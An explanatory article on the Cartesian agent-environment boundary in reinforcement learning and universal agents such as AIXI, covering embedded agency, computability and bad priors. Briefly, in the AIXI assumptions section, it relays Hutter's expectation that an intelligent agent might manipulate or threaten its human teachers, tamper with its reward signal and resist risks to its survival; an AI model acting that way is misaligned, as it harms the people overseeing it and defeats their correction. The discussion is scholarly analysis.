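# The Cartesian Agent-Environment Boundary in Reinforcement Learning and Universal Agents

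## What is the boundary between an agent and its environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. It divides every problem into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which receives those actions and produces the agent's perceptions. The theory of universal agents studies idealised learners that could cope with a vast range of environments, the best known being AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It uses the same division. In the strict form of this division, called a Cartesian boundary, only actions pass from the agent to the environment and only perceptions pass back.

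The mathematics of reinforcement learning and universal agents assumes a boundary between an agent and its environment, but no physical machine has one. A robot's program runs on a chip that warms the air around it, and a falling crate can destroy the chip and the program with it. For a lot of engineering, assuming the boundary does no harm.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a learning program steers a robot that fetches parcels in a warehouse. The program is the agent. At each step it picks one action from a fixed set: drive forward half a metre, turn left, turn right, grip or release. The wheels turn or slip, and something in the warehouse changes. The program then receives an observation, in this case a camera image and a battery reading, and a reward, which is always a single number. The designers might set the reward at +1 when a parcel lands on the packing table, −1 for a collision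 and 0 otherwise. The observation and reward together form the percept for that step, after which the program picks its next action.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this loop as the central picture of the field. The steps can vary in length, and the actions can be large or small. In the standard introduction, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) allow actions ranging from setting the voltage on a motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school.

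The record of everything that has passed back and forth is the history. With *a* for actions and *e* for percepts, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the history before step *t* as a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. The environment is a rule of the same sort running the other way. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) puts the whole arrangement into three definitions:

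- The interface is a pair of finite sets, the possible actions and the possible observations, with at least two members each. (With one action there would be nothing to choose, and with one observation nothing to learn from.)
- The agent is a function from histories to probability distributions over actions.
- The environment is a function from a history and an action to probability distributions over observations.

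The inputs to these functions already set the Cartesian boundary. The environment's response depends only on the history and the latest action, so it responds in the same way to two programs that issue the same commands, however they compute them. Neither the chip's temperature nor the program's source code is an input. The agent's choice depends only on the history, so an event in the warehouse can change what the robot does next only by changing what it perceives.

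What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a parcel that reaches the packing table ten steps from now adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the present return. This approach assumes that a single stream of numbers can express every goal worth having, which Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis.

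Most of the classical theory simplifies the environment to a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the environment's state, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. This Markov property requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. The state is its battery level, which is either high or low. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. A search begun on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and otherwise runs it down to low. A search begun on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. A short table of probabilities and expected rewards describes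 the entire environment. The battery's charge is the state of the environment even though the battery is inside the robot.

The warehouse robot has a harder problem because its camera shows only one stretch of shelving, and two aisles may look alike. This is partial observability, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the environment's state but not the state itself. The agent then needs some form of memory. If the robot remembers passing the loading dock two turns ago, it can tell that it is in aisle 7, even though the current image also fits aisle 3. Sutton and Barto compute a state that summarizes the history. The summary is good enough if any two histories with the same summary also give the same probabilities for the next observation, whatever the agent does. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the summary is a probability distribution over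 the hidden states. For example, the robot might assign a probability of one half to each aisle until it sees the dock. The theory of universal agents mostly uses whole histories instead of states.

### Where the line goes

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of their textbook that sets up the agent-environment loop, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. In reinforcement learning, the boundary is usually not the robot's casing, even though that is the obvious place to draw it.

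The program can issue any available command at any step, but it cannot fully control the speed of the wheels, which also depends on the battery, tyre wear and anything spilled on the floor. So the command belongs to the agent and the wheels belong to the environment. Motors, mechanical linkages and sensors are also part of the environment. When the framework is applied to a person or an animal, the muscles, skeleton and sense organs are too. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) likewise treats a camera as a part of the environment that the designer chooses.

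The computation of the reward is also outside the agent, even when a circuit inside the casing performs it. Sutton and Barto place it there because the reward defines the task. A program that could set its own reward to any number would do best by choosing the highest one and leaving the parcels on the shelf.

The rule is about control, and an agent may know a lot about things it does not control. Someone can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. Similarly, the warehouse program could have a perfect floor plan and a complete model of its motors, but the floor and motors would still be part of its environment.

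A machine has no single correct boundary between agent and environment. A robot may run one agent that decides which parcel to fetch and another that sets motor voltages, and the first agent's decision then becomes part of the second agent's state. The designer fixes the boundary by choosing the states, actions and rewards. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that some of an agent's key quantities depend on which boundary is chosen.

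Applied strictly, the rule leaves very little on the agent's side. The program cannot alter its processor or memory chips at will, so these would seem to belong to the environment too, leaving the agent only the choice of an action from a list. Sutton and Barto do not apply the rule this strictly, and nobody designing a controller needs to. But a chooser with no body, connected to the world at one narrow point, is a familiar figure in philosophy, and the boundary is called Cartesian because of it.

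### Why the boundary is "Cartesian"

René Descartes held that mind and body are really distinct, meaning that either could exist without the other. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* summarises the argument, this is because the mind thinks and has no extension in space, while the body has extension and does not think. Descartes then had to explain how two such different things affect each other, and he gave the main role to the pineal gland, a small organ in the middle of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland*, he thought that stimulation of the sense organs produces a pattern on the surface of the gland, which the soul perceives. When the soul wills a movement, the gland shifts and sends a fine fluid through the nerves to the muscles. The reinforcement learning loop is very nearly the same arrangement,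 with a program in place of the soul, and camera images and motor commands in place of the patterns and fluid at the gland.

The term "Cartesian" only loosely fits both Descartes and reinforcement learning. Descartes also wrote that the soul is joined to the whole body, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that he held the "Cartesian" view of interaction at all. In reinforcement learning, the term describes the structure of a model and doesn't imply that minds are a separate substance.

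Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, defines the boundary as one crossed only by incoming sensory information and outgoing motor outputs. Two of his examples don't fit this definition. A psychedelic mushroom changes how a person thinks, not only what they see, and an anvil that an agent drops on its own head stops its thinking altogether. Neither could happen in a Cartesian universe, where the environment can affect the agent only through its senses. Arbital's entry *Cartesian agent* describes the usual formal version, in which two separate Turing machines (abstract computers) exchange signals. A human being, by contrast, is made of the same type of atoms as the environment.

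In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) compare the traditional framework to dualism in the theory of mind. They call the framework quite successful as a working hypothesis, but note that it makes the agent immortal and its computing resources independent of the world's. They also warn that an agent may take large risks with its memory and hardware if it does not recognise that something could alter them. They propose a formal measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify.

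A dualistic agent is one that people define and analyse as if a Cartesian boundary separated it from its environment. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, and that world carries out its computation. Both terms can apply to the same warehouse robot, which is physically embedded even when a textbook describes it as dualistic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses "decoupled" in much the same sense as "dualistic", to mean that the theory treats the policy as separate from the world it inhabits.

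Often only the designer assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. A simple learner that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action does not represent whether the environment could rewrite it. In AIXI, the assumption shapes the agent's own hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist that believes it is interacting with its environment from the outside.

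*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian" in a newer sense that is easy to confuse with this one. In assistants built on large language models, its "cut" separates the trained model from the surrounding software that stores its notes, executes its tool calls and determines when to stop. That cut lies inside the control system, whereas the Cartesian boundary of reinforcement learning separates the agent from everything else.

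### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference between dualistic and embedded agents with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. He can hold every possible game in his head and is unsure only which one he is playing. He narrows it down by ruling out games that are inconsistent with what he sees on the screen. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

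Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and she has none of Alexei's advantages. She has no function to feed actions into, because the action she takes is itself a fact about the world. This makes it hard to say what choosing is. The usual method is to work out what would follow from each action and take the best one. But suppose Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will turn left. Turning right then has probability zero, so the usual formula for the probability of a result B given an action A, P(A and B) divided by P(A), gives 0/0 when A is turning right.

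She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one accurate, detailed model of it, let alone all the candidate models. She can change her own workings, and must consider whether a change will preserve her goals. And because she is made of parts, some of them may come to work against the rest.

Demski and Garrabrant use these difficulties to identify four features of an embedded agent. It lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as its environment. They warn against treating the four as separate. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, making it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

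Alexei is dualistic only in relation to the game, and only because engineers built a console whose games reach him through the screen and speakers. He still has a body, sits in a room, and could unplug the console as well as press its buttons. A Cartesian boundary in practice is a similar separation, which holds well enough for some purpose as long as the hardware maintains it.

### The robot outside the textbook

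The boundary between the warehouse robot and its environment holds well enough on most days, but it can fail in at least six ways. A forklift that hits the robot's body can also break the processor inside, and the interface has no percept for the agent's destruction. If the robot chalks a cross on each empty shelf and looks for the crosses the next morning, part of its memory is in the environment. The interaction loop assumes that the world waits for each action, but in the warehouse parcels keep arriving and the battery keeps draining while the program computes. The processor gives off heat and radio noise that other machines may pick up, although neither is in the robot's set of actions. A technician can install new code overnight, after which the same history leads to a different action. And if forty robots run the same program, one robot's decision is strong evidence about what the others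 will do when they see the same thing.

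## What does AIXI assume about its inputs and outputs?

AIXI is a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action that leads to the highest total reward on average. Its definition fits on one line, and the mathematics contains all of its assumptions, whereas the designers of a warehouse robot may never write down what they assume about the robot's boundary.

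### Two machines and two tapes

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Both machines can only move forward along these tapes, and neither can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each machine also does its calculations on a work tape that the other can't read or change. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) also describes AIXI's environment as a machine with one-way input and output tapes.

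So far the two machines are symmetrical, and either could be the agent. Hutter breaks the symmetry by making one part of each percept a reward. He expected that people would eventually serve as the environment and would want to teach the agent what is good and bad, not the other way round.

### Actions as inputs

In this theory, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of percepts for any sequence of actions. The notation is

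ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

which stands for the probability that the environment ν (the Greek letter nu) produces the percepts e₁ to eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. Everything to the right of the double bar is an input, and the environment assigns no probability to it.

Suppose the warehouse robot can look into the left or the right aisle, and each holds a parcel half the time. Then ν(parcel ‖ left) is 0.5, whether the robot goes left every day or once a year. Adding the probabilities of both percepts for both actions gives 2, so ν can't be a probability distribution over whole histories. Hutter originally called such rules "conditional". Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, prefers "contextual", because the probabilities don't come from conditioning a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

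The rule must also be chronological, meaning that a percept may depend on past and present actions but not on future ones. If two sequences of actions first differ at turn 4, the percepts up to turn 3 have the same probabilities under both. Hutter's machines satisfy this condition automatically because the environment can't read an action that the agent hasn't written yet.

The probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because a program may loop forever without producing another percept. A rule for assigning probabilities that allows this gap is called a semimeasure. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) informally treats the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every chronological semimeasure that is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can estimate each probability increasingly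 well from below, without necessarily determining how close the estimate is.

A policy π supplies the probabilities of the actions. Multiplying policy and environment turn by turn gives the history distribution, the probability of everything that passes between them:

P(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

The single bar means "given". Each single-turn factor of ν is the ratio of two of the longer probabilities. For example, ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) is ν(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂) divided by ν(e₁ ‖ a₁). If the robot's policy is to go left with probability 0.7, the history "left, parcel" has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This product expresses the Cartesian boundary mathematically, since a designer can replace either the policy or the environment without changing the other's factors.

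### Weighing every environment

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages over all of them. The average is the universal mixture, written with the Greek letter xi:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The sum runs over every environment ν in the hypothesis class, and w(ν) is the weight of ν before the first turn. A common choice is w(ν) = 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe starts with eight times the weight of one that takes 13. The lengths depend on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs (in effect, the programming language), so each choice of machine gives a slightly different AIXI.

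*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the same mixture in terms of deterministic programs. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and AIXI discards a program as soon as its output differs from the actual percept. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

In general, AIXI reweights each environment by how well it predicted the latest percept. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's website demonstrating AIXI and its relatives, gives the new weight as the old weight times the probability that the environment assigned to the percept, divided by the probability that the whole mixture assigned to it.

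### Two environments and two turns

A small example shows how learning and planning fit together. Suppose there are two possible environments, and the agent has two turns. Environment A, with weight 2/3, gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. Environment B, with weight 1/3, reverses these rewards. The agent's percept is just the reward.

| First action | First reward | Probability | Weight of A afterwards | Best second action | Total reward |
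|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | Left | 2 |
| Left | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | Right | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | Left | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | Right | 2 |

Starting left is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. Starting right is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, so the agent goes left.

Choosing left does nothing to the weights. After the agent has sent its action, but before the reward arrives, A still has weight 2/3 and B still has 1/3. Only the reward changes them. If it is 1, the new weight of A is (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0) = 1. With less reliable payments the change would be smaller. If left paid 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, a reward of 1 would raise A's weight to 18/19. The action matters here only because it determines which reward each environment predicts. (In a mixture that predicted actions too, the choice of left could itself be evidence for A.)

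The agent also gains 1/3 by seeing the first reward before it chooses its second action. If it had to commit to both actions in advance, its best plan would be to go left twice, which is worth 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

### AIXI in one line

AIXI does the same calculation with the universal mixture and a much longer future. At turn k it chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

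The brackets after each max or Σ show what it ranges over. The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the present turn and m is the last turn that the agent plans for.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the last turn. Each r is part of the percept e for the same turn.
- ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) weights each possible future by its probability under the mixture. The actions and percepts before turn k are the ones that have already occurred.
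- Σ(eₖ) adds up the results over all possible percepts at turn k, which gives an average over what the environment might do.
- max(aₘ) takes the best action at turn m, and arg max(aₖ) returns the best action itself instead of its value.

The maxima and sums alternate because actions and percepts do. At each future turn the agent will have received the earlier percepts but not the later ones, so it picks the best action for each history that could have led there. This method, called expectimax, is like a chess program's search through moves and replies, except that it averages over the replies instead of assuming the worst one.

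### Six assumptions about the interface

The definition contains six assumptions about what passes between AIXI and its environment.

1. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite and never change. With infinitely many actions there might be no best one. Hutter argues that one large set, such as all strings of 2³² symbols, could serve every purpose. But a general-purpose interface makes some tasks harder. An agent that plays tic-tac-toe through a camera and a monitor also has to learn to see and draw.

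2. The agent and the environment take strict turns. Leike grants that separate time steps may seem unnatural for a robot in a continuously changing world, but notes that its electronics work in discrete steps anyway. Hutter's framework can also represent simultaneous moves, if the environment ignores the latest action until it has sent its percept. The agent can never miss a turn, because its policy gives an action after every history.

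3. Nothing in the environment can alter the policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's description, events in the environment never overwrite AIXI's policy, although percepts do affect which action it takes. The later maxima in the formula depend on this. They assume that at every turn up to m, AIXI will still be there, choosing whatever is best by the same standard.

4. The environment responds only to the actions that the agent sends, because it can't read the agent's work tape.

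5. The agent has unlimited time and memory between turns. It keeps the entire history and evaluates the whole formula before it acts. Hutter illustrates this with RSA, a widely used encryption method whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. For AIXI, breaking RSA is easy, because a short program can find the factors by brute force and the time it takes doesn't count. Hutter regards this separation of learning speed from computing time as one of the main insights behind the theory.

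6. The reward arrives as part of the percept. AIXI receives a number, which may or may not reflect how well it did the task. Hutter foresaw that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get higher rewards, or tamper with the reward signal directly. He thought AIXI would probably resist tampering that put its long-term survival at risk. In the formula, though, survival counts only through the rewards that it brings.

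Some of these assumptions are mainly mathematical conveniences. Leike treats finite sets and bounded rewards as technical conditions that help guarantee that a best policy exists, and thinks it would be interesting to relax them. Two others make the model dualistic, namely that nothing can alter the policy and that the agent affects the environment only through its actions. Leike considers this model accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or a video game, but often false for agents in the real world.

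### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict its environment only if the true environment is in its hypothesis class. That class contains no world that includes AIXI itself, because AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers. The requirement otherwise seems mild, since the class is so large. Leike points out that current physical theories are computable and that there is no evidence that the universe isn't.

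Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI. If one could, someone could write an environment that runs this program to compute AIXI's action at each turn. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes the computed action. From the first time the agent does anything else, it gives a reward of 1 at every turn. This adversarial environment is computable, so it is in AIXI's class of environments with some positive weight w.

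In this environment AIXI always receives a reward of 0, so its forecast of its future reward (as an average per turn, between 0 and 1) falls towards 0 and eventually drops below w. However, every percept so far is consistent with the adversarial environment, so AIXI still gives that environment a weight of at least w. If the environment is real, any other action would earn 1 per turn from now on. AIXI must therefore value switching at w or more, which is higher than its forecast for carrying on, so it should switch. This contradicts the assumption that the program already computes AIXI's best actions, so no such program exists.

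AIXI may not even be limit computable. A function is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, even if nobody can tell when the guesses are close enough. Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter identify two obstacles. The first is that when two actions have exactly the same value, a program that keeps refining its estimates may never be able to confirm the tie.

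The other obstacle is that the original definition for an infinite future counts only the rewards in histories that never end. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, and another gives a reward of 0.01 followed by zero reward forever, AIXI as originally defined would choose the second. With this definition, AIXI is not limit computable, at least for some choices of universal machine. Leike and Hutter fix the definition by counting every reward the agent receives. For any chosen margin, an agent that comes within that margin of the best possible value is then limit computable.

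AIXI can still act in a computable environment, because the environment receives AIXI's actions as inputs and never has to compute them. A problem arises when a percept depends on what an AIXI would do. Suppose an environment passes each of the agent's actions to a second AIXI as a percept, then shows the agent the second AIXI's reply. This environment is deterministic, and Wyeth and Hutter note that a deterministic environment in the class must be computable as long as it keeps producing percepts. If this environment were in the class, we could therefore compute AIXI's choices by sending percepts to the second AIXI and reading its replies, which Leike and Hutter proved is impossible.

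Meulemans and colleagues also conclude that an AIXI interacting with another AIXI does not have the true environment among its hypotheses. The same argument applies to a world that runs AIXI on its own hardware, since that world would have to compute AIXI's actions as well. If physics is computable, no such hardware can exist, and a real machine can only approximate AIXI.

### AIXItl, the bounded version

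Hutter's own computable version of AIXI is AIXItl, in which t limits the computing time per turn and l limits the length in bits of the programs it considers. Hutter considered keeping AIXI's formula and restricting the mixture to environments with short, fast programs, but rejected this as useless in practice because the agent would still have to plan by going through every sequence of actions and percepts. In chess, such an agent would outperform only other brute-force players, which are very weak if their computing time is reasonable.

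AIXItl compares whole policies instead. The paper that introduced AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, already contained the basic idea of running every program within the two limits and picking the best output. To find the best one, Hutter requires each program to produce a rating along with its action. The rating is a claim about how much reward the program would collect if it made all the decisions from now on. AIXItl then works as follows:

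1. Before the first turn, go through every possible proof of a fixed length p. Keep the programs for which there is a proof that they never overrate themselves, meaning that their rating never exceeds their expected reward under the universal mixture ξ.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. At each turn, run the remaining programs on the history so far. Give a rating of 0 to any program that takes longer than t steps.
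4. Carry out the action of the program with the highest rating, read the percept and return to step 3.

By these ratings, AIXItl does at least as well as any program that meets the limits and has such a proof. But a program that chooses excellent actions may not be selected if no short proof supports a high rating for it. The selected program can also change from turn to turn, so each program must be able to continue what another one started.

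Each turn takes roughly 2ˡ × t computing time, and the search for proofs, which runs only once, takes about p² × 2ᵖ more. If l were only 100 bits, the agent would have to run about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs per turn. At a billionth of a second each, that would take about 40 trillion years.

AIXItl replaces unlimited computation with a fixed limit, but the environment still does not advance until AIXItl finishes computing. Because AIXItl is computable, a computable environment can contain a copy of it, and the mixture ξ includes such environments. However, the programs that choose AIXItl's actions each have only t steps per turn, while AIXItl needs about 2ˡ times as many, so none of them could predict what a copy of AIXItl will do by running it.

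## What does the separation make possible?

Because the environment takes actions as inputs, it has a response to every action, including those the agent never takes. If the warehouse robot always turns left at the loading dock, the model still gives a probability of finding a parcel on the right. The agent can compare the two turns by putting each into the same function.

Demski and Garrabrant show how a choice can go wrong without such a function. In their five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about the money. The choice is trivial for a dualistic agent, since the world is a function that turns the input 5 into $5 and the input 10 into $10. But suppose the agent is part of the world, knows its own source code, and searches for proofs about the consequences of its choices. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more than taking the $10, and otherwise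 takes the $10. Given enough time to search, this agent finds such a proof and takes the $5.

The agent goes wrong by proving the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If it found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So the agent finds the proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

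A dualistic agent avoids this because its choice is not one of the facts it reasons about. The choice is assumed to affect the world only through the action sent, so the agent can change the action in its model and keep everything else the same.

### Finding the best policy

Once every action has a consequence, every policy has a value in every environment, which is the discounted reward it would collect there on average. The best policy is the one with the highest value. An agent can work that value out one turn at a time with the Bellman equation:

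V(h) = max(a) Σ(e) ν(e | ha) · (r + γV(hae))

Here V(h) is the best achievable value after history h. The maximum and the sum work as in AIXI's formula, and each percept contributes its immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the resulting longer history.

Suppose the robot is near a parcel and γ is 0.9. Gripping at once succeeds with probability 0.6, and success earns a reward of 1. If the robot first drives half a metre closer, which earns no reward, gripping succeeds with probability 0.9. Either way, the task ends after one attempt. Gripping at once is worth 0.6, while driving closer is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the robot should drive closer.

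With finite sets, bounded rewards and discounts that have a finite sum, there is always an optimal deterministic policy. Leike adds that an agent that reaches a history will still do what it had planned to do there, provided that it discounts a given turn's reward by the same factor whenever it plans. Like AIXI's formula, the recursion relies on nothing altering the policy between turns.

### Learning along the actual history

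An agent that does not know its environment can plan with a mixture such as ξ instead. If the true environment μ (the Greek letter mu) is one of the hypotheses, the agent's predictions become accurate along the history that it actually produces. Leike gives the argument in a general form, which runs as follows:

1. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w(μ) · μ. Dropping all the others leaves ξ(percepts ‖ actions) ≥ w(μ) · μ(percepts ‖ actions). This property is called dominance.
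2. Multiply both sides by the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions. These factors are the same on both sides, because the policy does not depend on which environment is real. The inequality now covers whole histories.
3. It follows that the agent never gives probability zero to anything that can really happen.
4. A theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 says that under this condition the two sets of predictions merge. With probability 1, the agent's probabilities for future events, even very distant ones, get arbitrarily close to the true ones.
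5. The value of a policy is an average over possible futures, so the agent's forecast of its own reward also approaches the truth.

In a deterministic environment, an agent that always predicts the percept it considers most likely makes only a limited number of mistakes. Whenever it is wrong, it gave the actual percept a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake at least halves the mixture's probability for the whole sequence of percepts. By dominance, that probability never falls below w(μ). An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has weight 1/1024, so the agent makes at most 10 mistakes, however long it runs.

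All of this requires the problem to be realizable, meaning that the mixture includes μ. Step 1 fails if it doesn't, as when AIXI's environment contains another AIXI.

### Scoring different agents

The hypotheses describe only how percepts follow from actions, so none of them has to include the agent. Researchers can therefore put any agent with the right interface into any of the environments and compare the results. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used this to define a universal score for intelligence, which they understood as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A policy's score is the weighted sum of its values in all the environments in the class. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same weights as AIXI, because the score is then the quantity that AIXI maximises.

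Video games are a practical example of the same idea. Leike describes tests in which DQN, a learning program from the mid-2010s, reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari 2600 games. The comparison makes sense because the person and the program played the same games.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A well-defined score does not guarantee that AIXI is a good agent in any objective sense. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class includes all computable environments.

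To see why, suppose some rival did at least as well as the spinning robot everywhere and better somewhere. The two must act differently at some point, say after a history h, when the spinner spins again and the rival drives forward. Now take an environment that produces exactly the percepts in h, then gives a reward of 1 on every later turn if the next action is a spin, and 0 on every later turn otherwise. A program can compute this environment because it only has to store one finite history and one action. The spinner does better there, so the rival does not do at least as well everywhere. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". They exist because the theory allows any computable rule for responding to actions, however arbitrary.

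Weighting the environments by simplicity makes some policies better than others, but the ranking then depends on the weights, which depend on the choice of universal machine. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because changing the machine raises the limit on mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. Their "dogmatic prior" can be built for any computable policy, such as always turning left. It puts a large weight on an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates.

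Suppose this environment has a weight of 0.91, the ordinary mixture has the other 0.09, and values range from 0 to 1. If the agent expects a value of 0.3 from turning left, it will keep turning left, because turning right can be worth at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. Experience won't change this, because both hypotheses predict the same percepts for an agent that turns left, so their weights stay the same. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

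An "indifference prior" makes every policy optimal for an AIXI that plans for a fixed number of turns. The prior averages over every way of scrambling the agent's actions during those turns, so all actions look equally good.

As a result, an AIXI built on one universal Turing machine can score close to the minimum on an intelligence test built on another. If the test is built on a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal requires short translations to and from a reference machine, but somebody then has to choose the reference machine.

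### Why the agent may stop exploring

Bad priors can do lasting damage because the agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge only for the policy it follows. A robot that always turns left learns what happens on the left, but it can stay wrong forever about the aisle on the right. If it wrongly expects little reward there, it will never turn right and discover its mistake.

This can happen to AIXI with any prior. Leike presents a proof by Laurent Orseau, who named the problem the "good enough effect". An example is an environment with a button that gives a reward of 1/2 at every turn and detours that give no reward. Each detour lasts so long that discounting makes any later reward almost worthless, and later detours last even longer.

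If AIXI kept taking detours forever, its forecasts along its own history would become accurate, so it would eventually expect almost no reward from another detour. But this environment is deterministic and correctly predicts every percept, so its weight in AIXI's mixture never falls below its initial value w. AIXI could therefore expect at least w/2 from pressing the button instead, so it must eventually stop taking detours. Now suppose a second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on the first step of the detour leads to a reward of 1 at every turn. AIXI would receive the same percepts in both environments, so it would keep collecting 1/2.

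Thompson sampling helps by making the agent explore more. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. However, the best possible value is measured from wherever the agent has ended up, and Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet this kind of standard by falling into a trap where no policy could do any better.

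### Simulators and recordings

Engineers also use the separation. A program that accepts the robot's commands and returns camera images and rewards can stand in for the warehouse, so that crashes during training do not damage anything real. One team can test the motors with a simple script while another trains the policy in simulation. But a simulator with a matching interface may still be inaccurate. If its floors are less slippery than the real ones, the policy may learn to take corners too fast.

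A recording is more limited than a simulator because it contains only the responses to actions that the robot took. But each recorded step remains useful after the policy changes, since the response depended on the action and not on the program that chose it. DQN stored its recent steps and repeatedly trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Leike credits this technique as one of two innovations that made DQN's results possible.

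### Language models and their runtimes

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a division in language-model agents between the trained model, which it calls the predictive core, and the software around it, which it calls the runtime. This division brings similar benefits, although it lies inside the agent. Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair a program. The model writes a command to run the program's tests. The runtime checks whether the command is allowed and, if so, runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the runtime's stopping rule applies.

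The separation lets the model hand calculations and searches to tools whose results people can check. Developers can also log every command, limit how often the model uses tools, block certain ones, or run the model's code in a sandbox (an isolated area where mistakes do little damage). They can change these controls without retraining the model.

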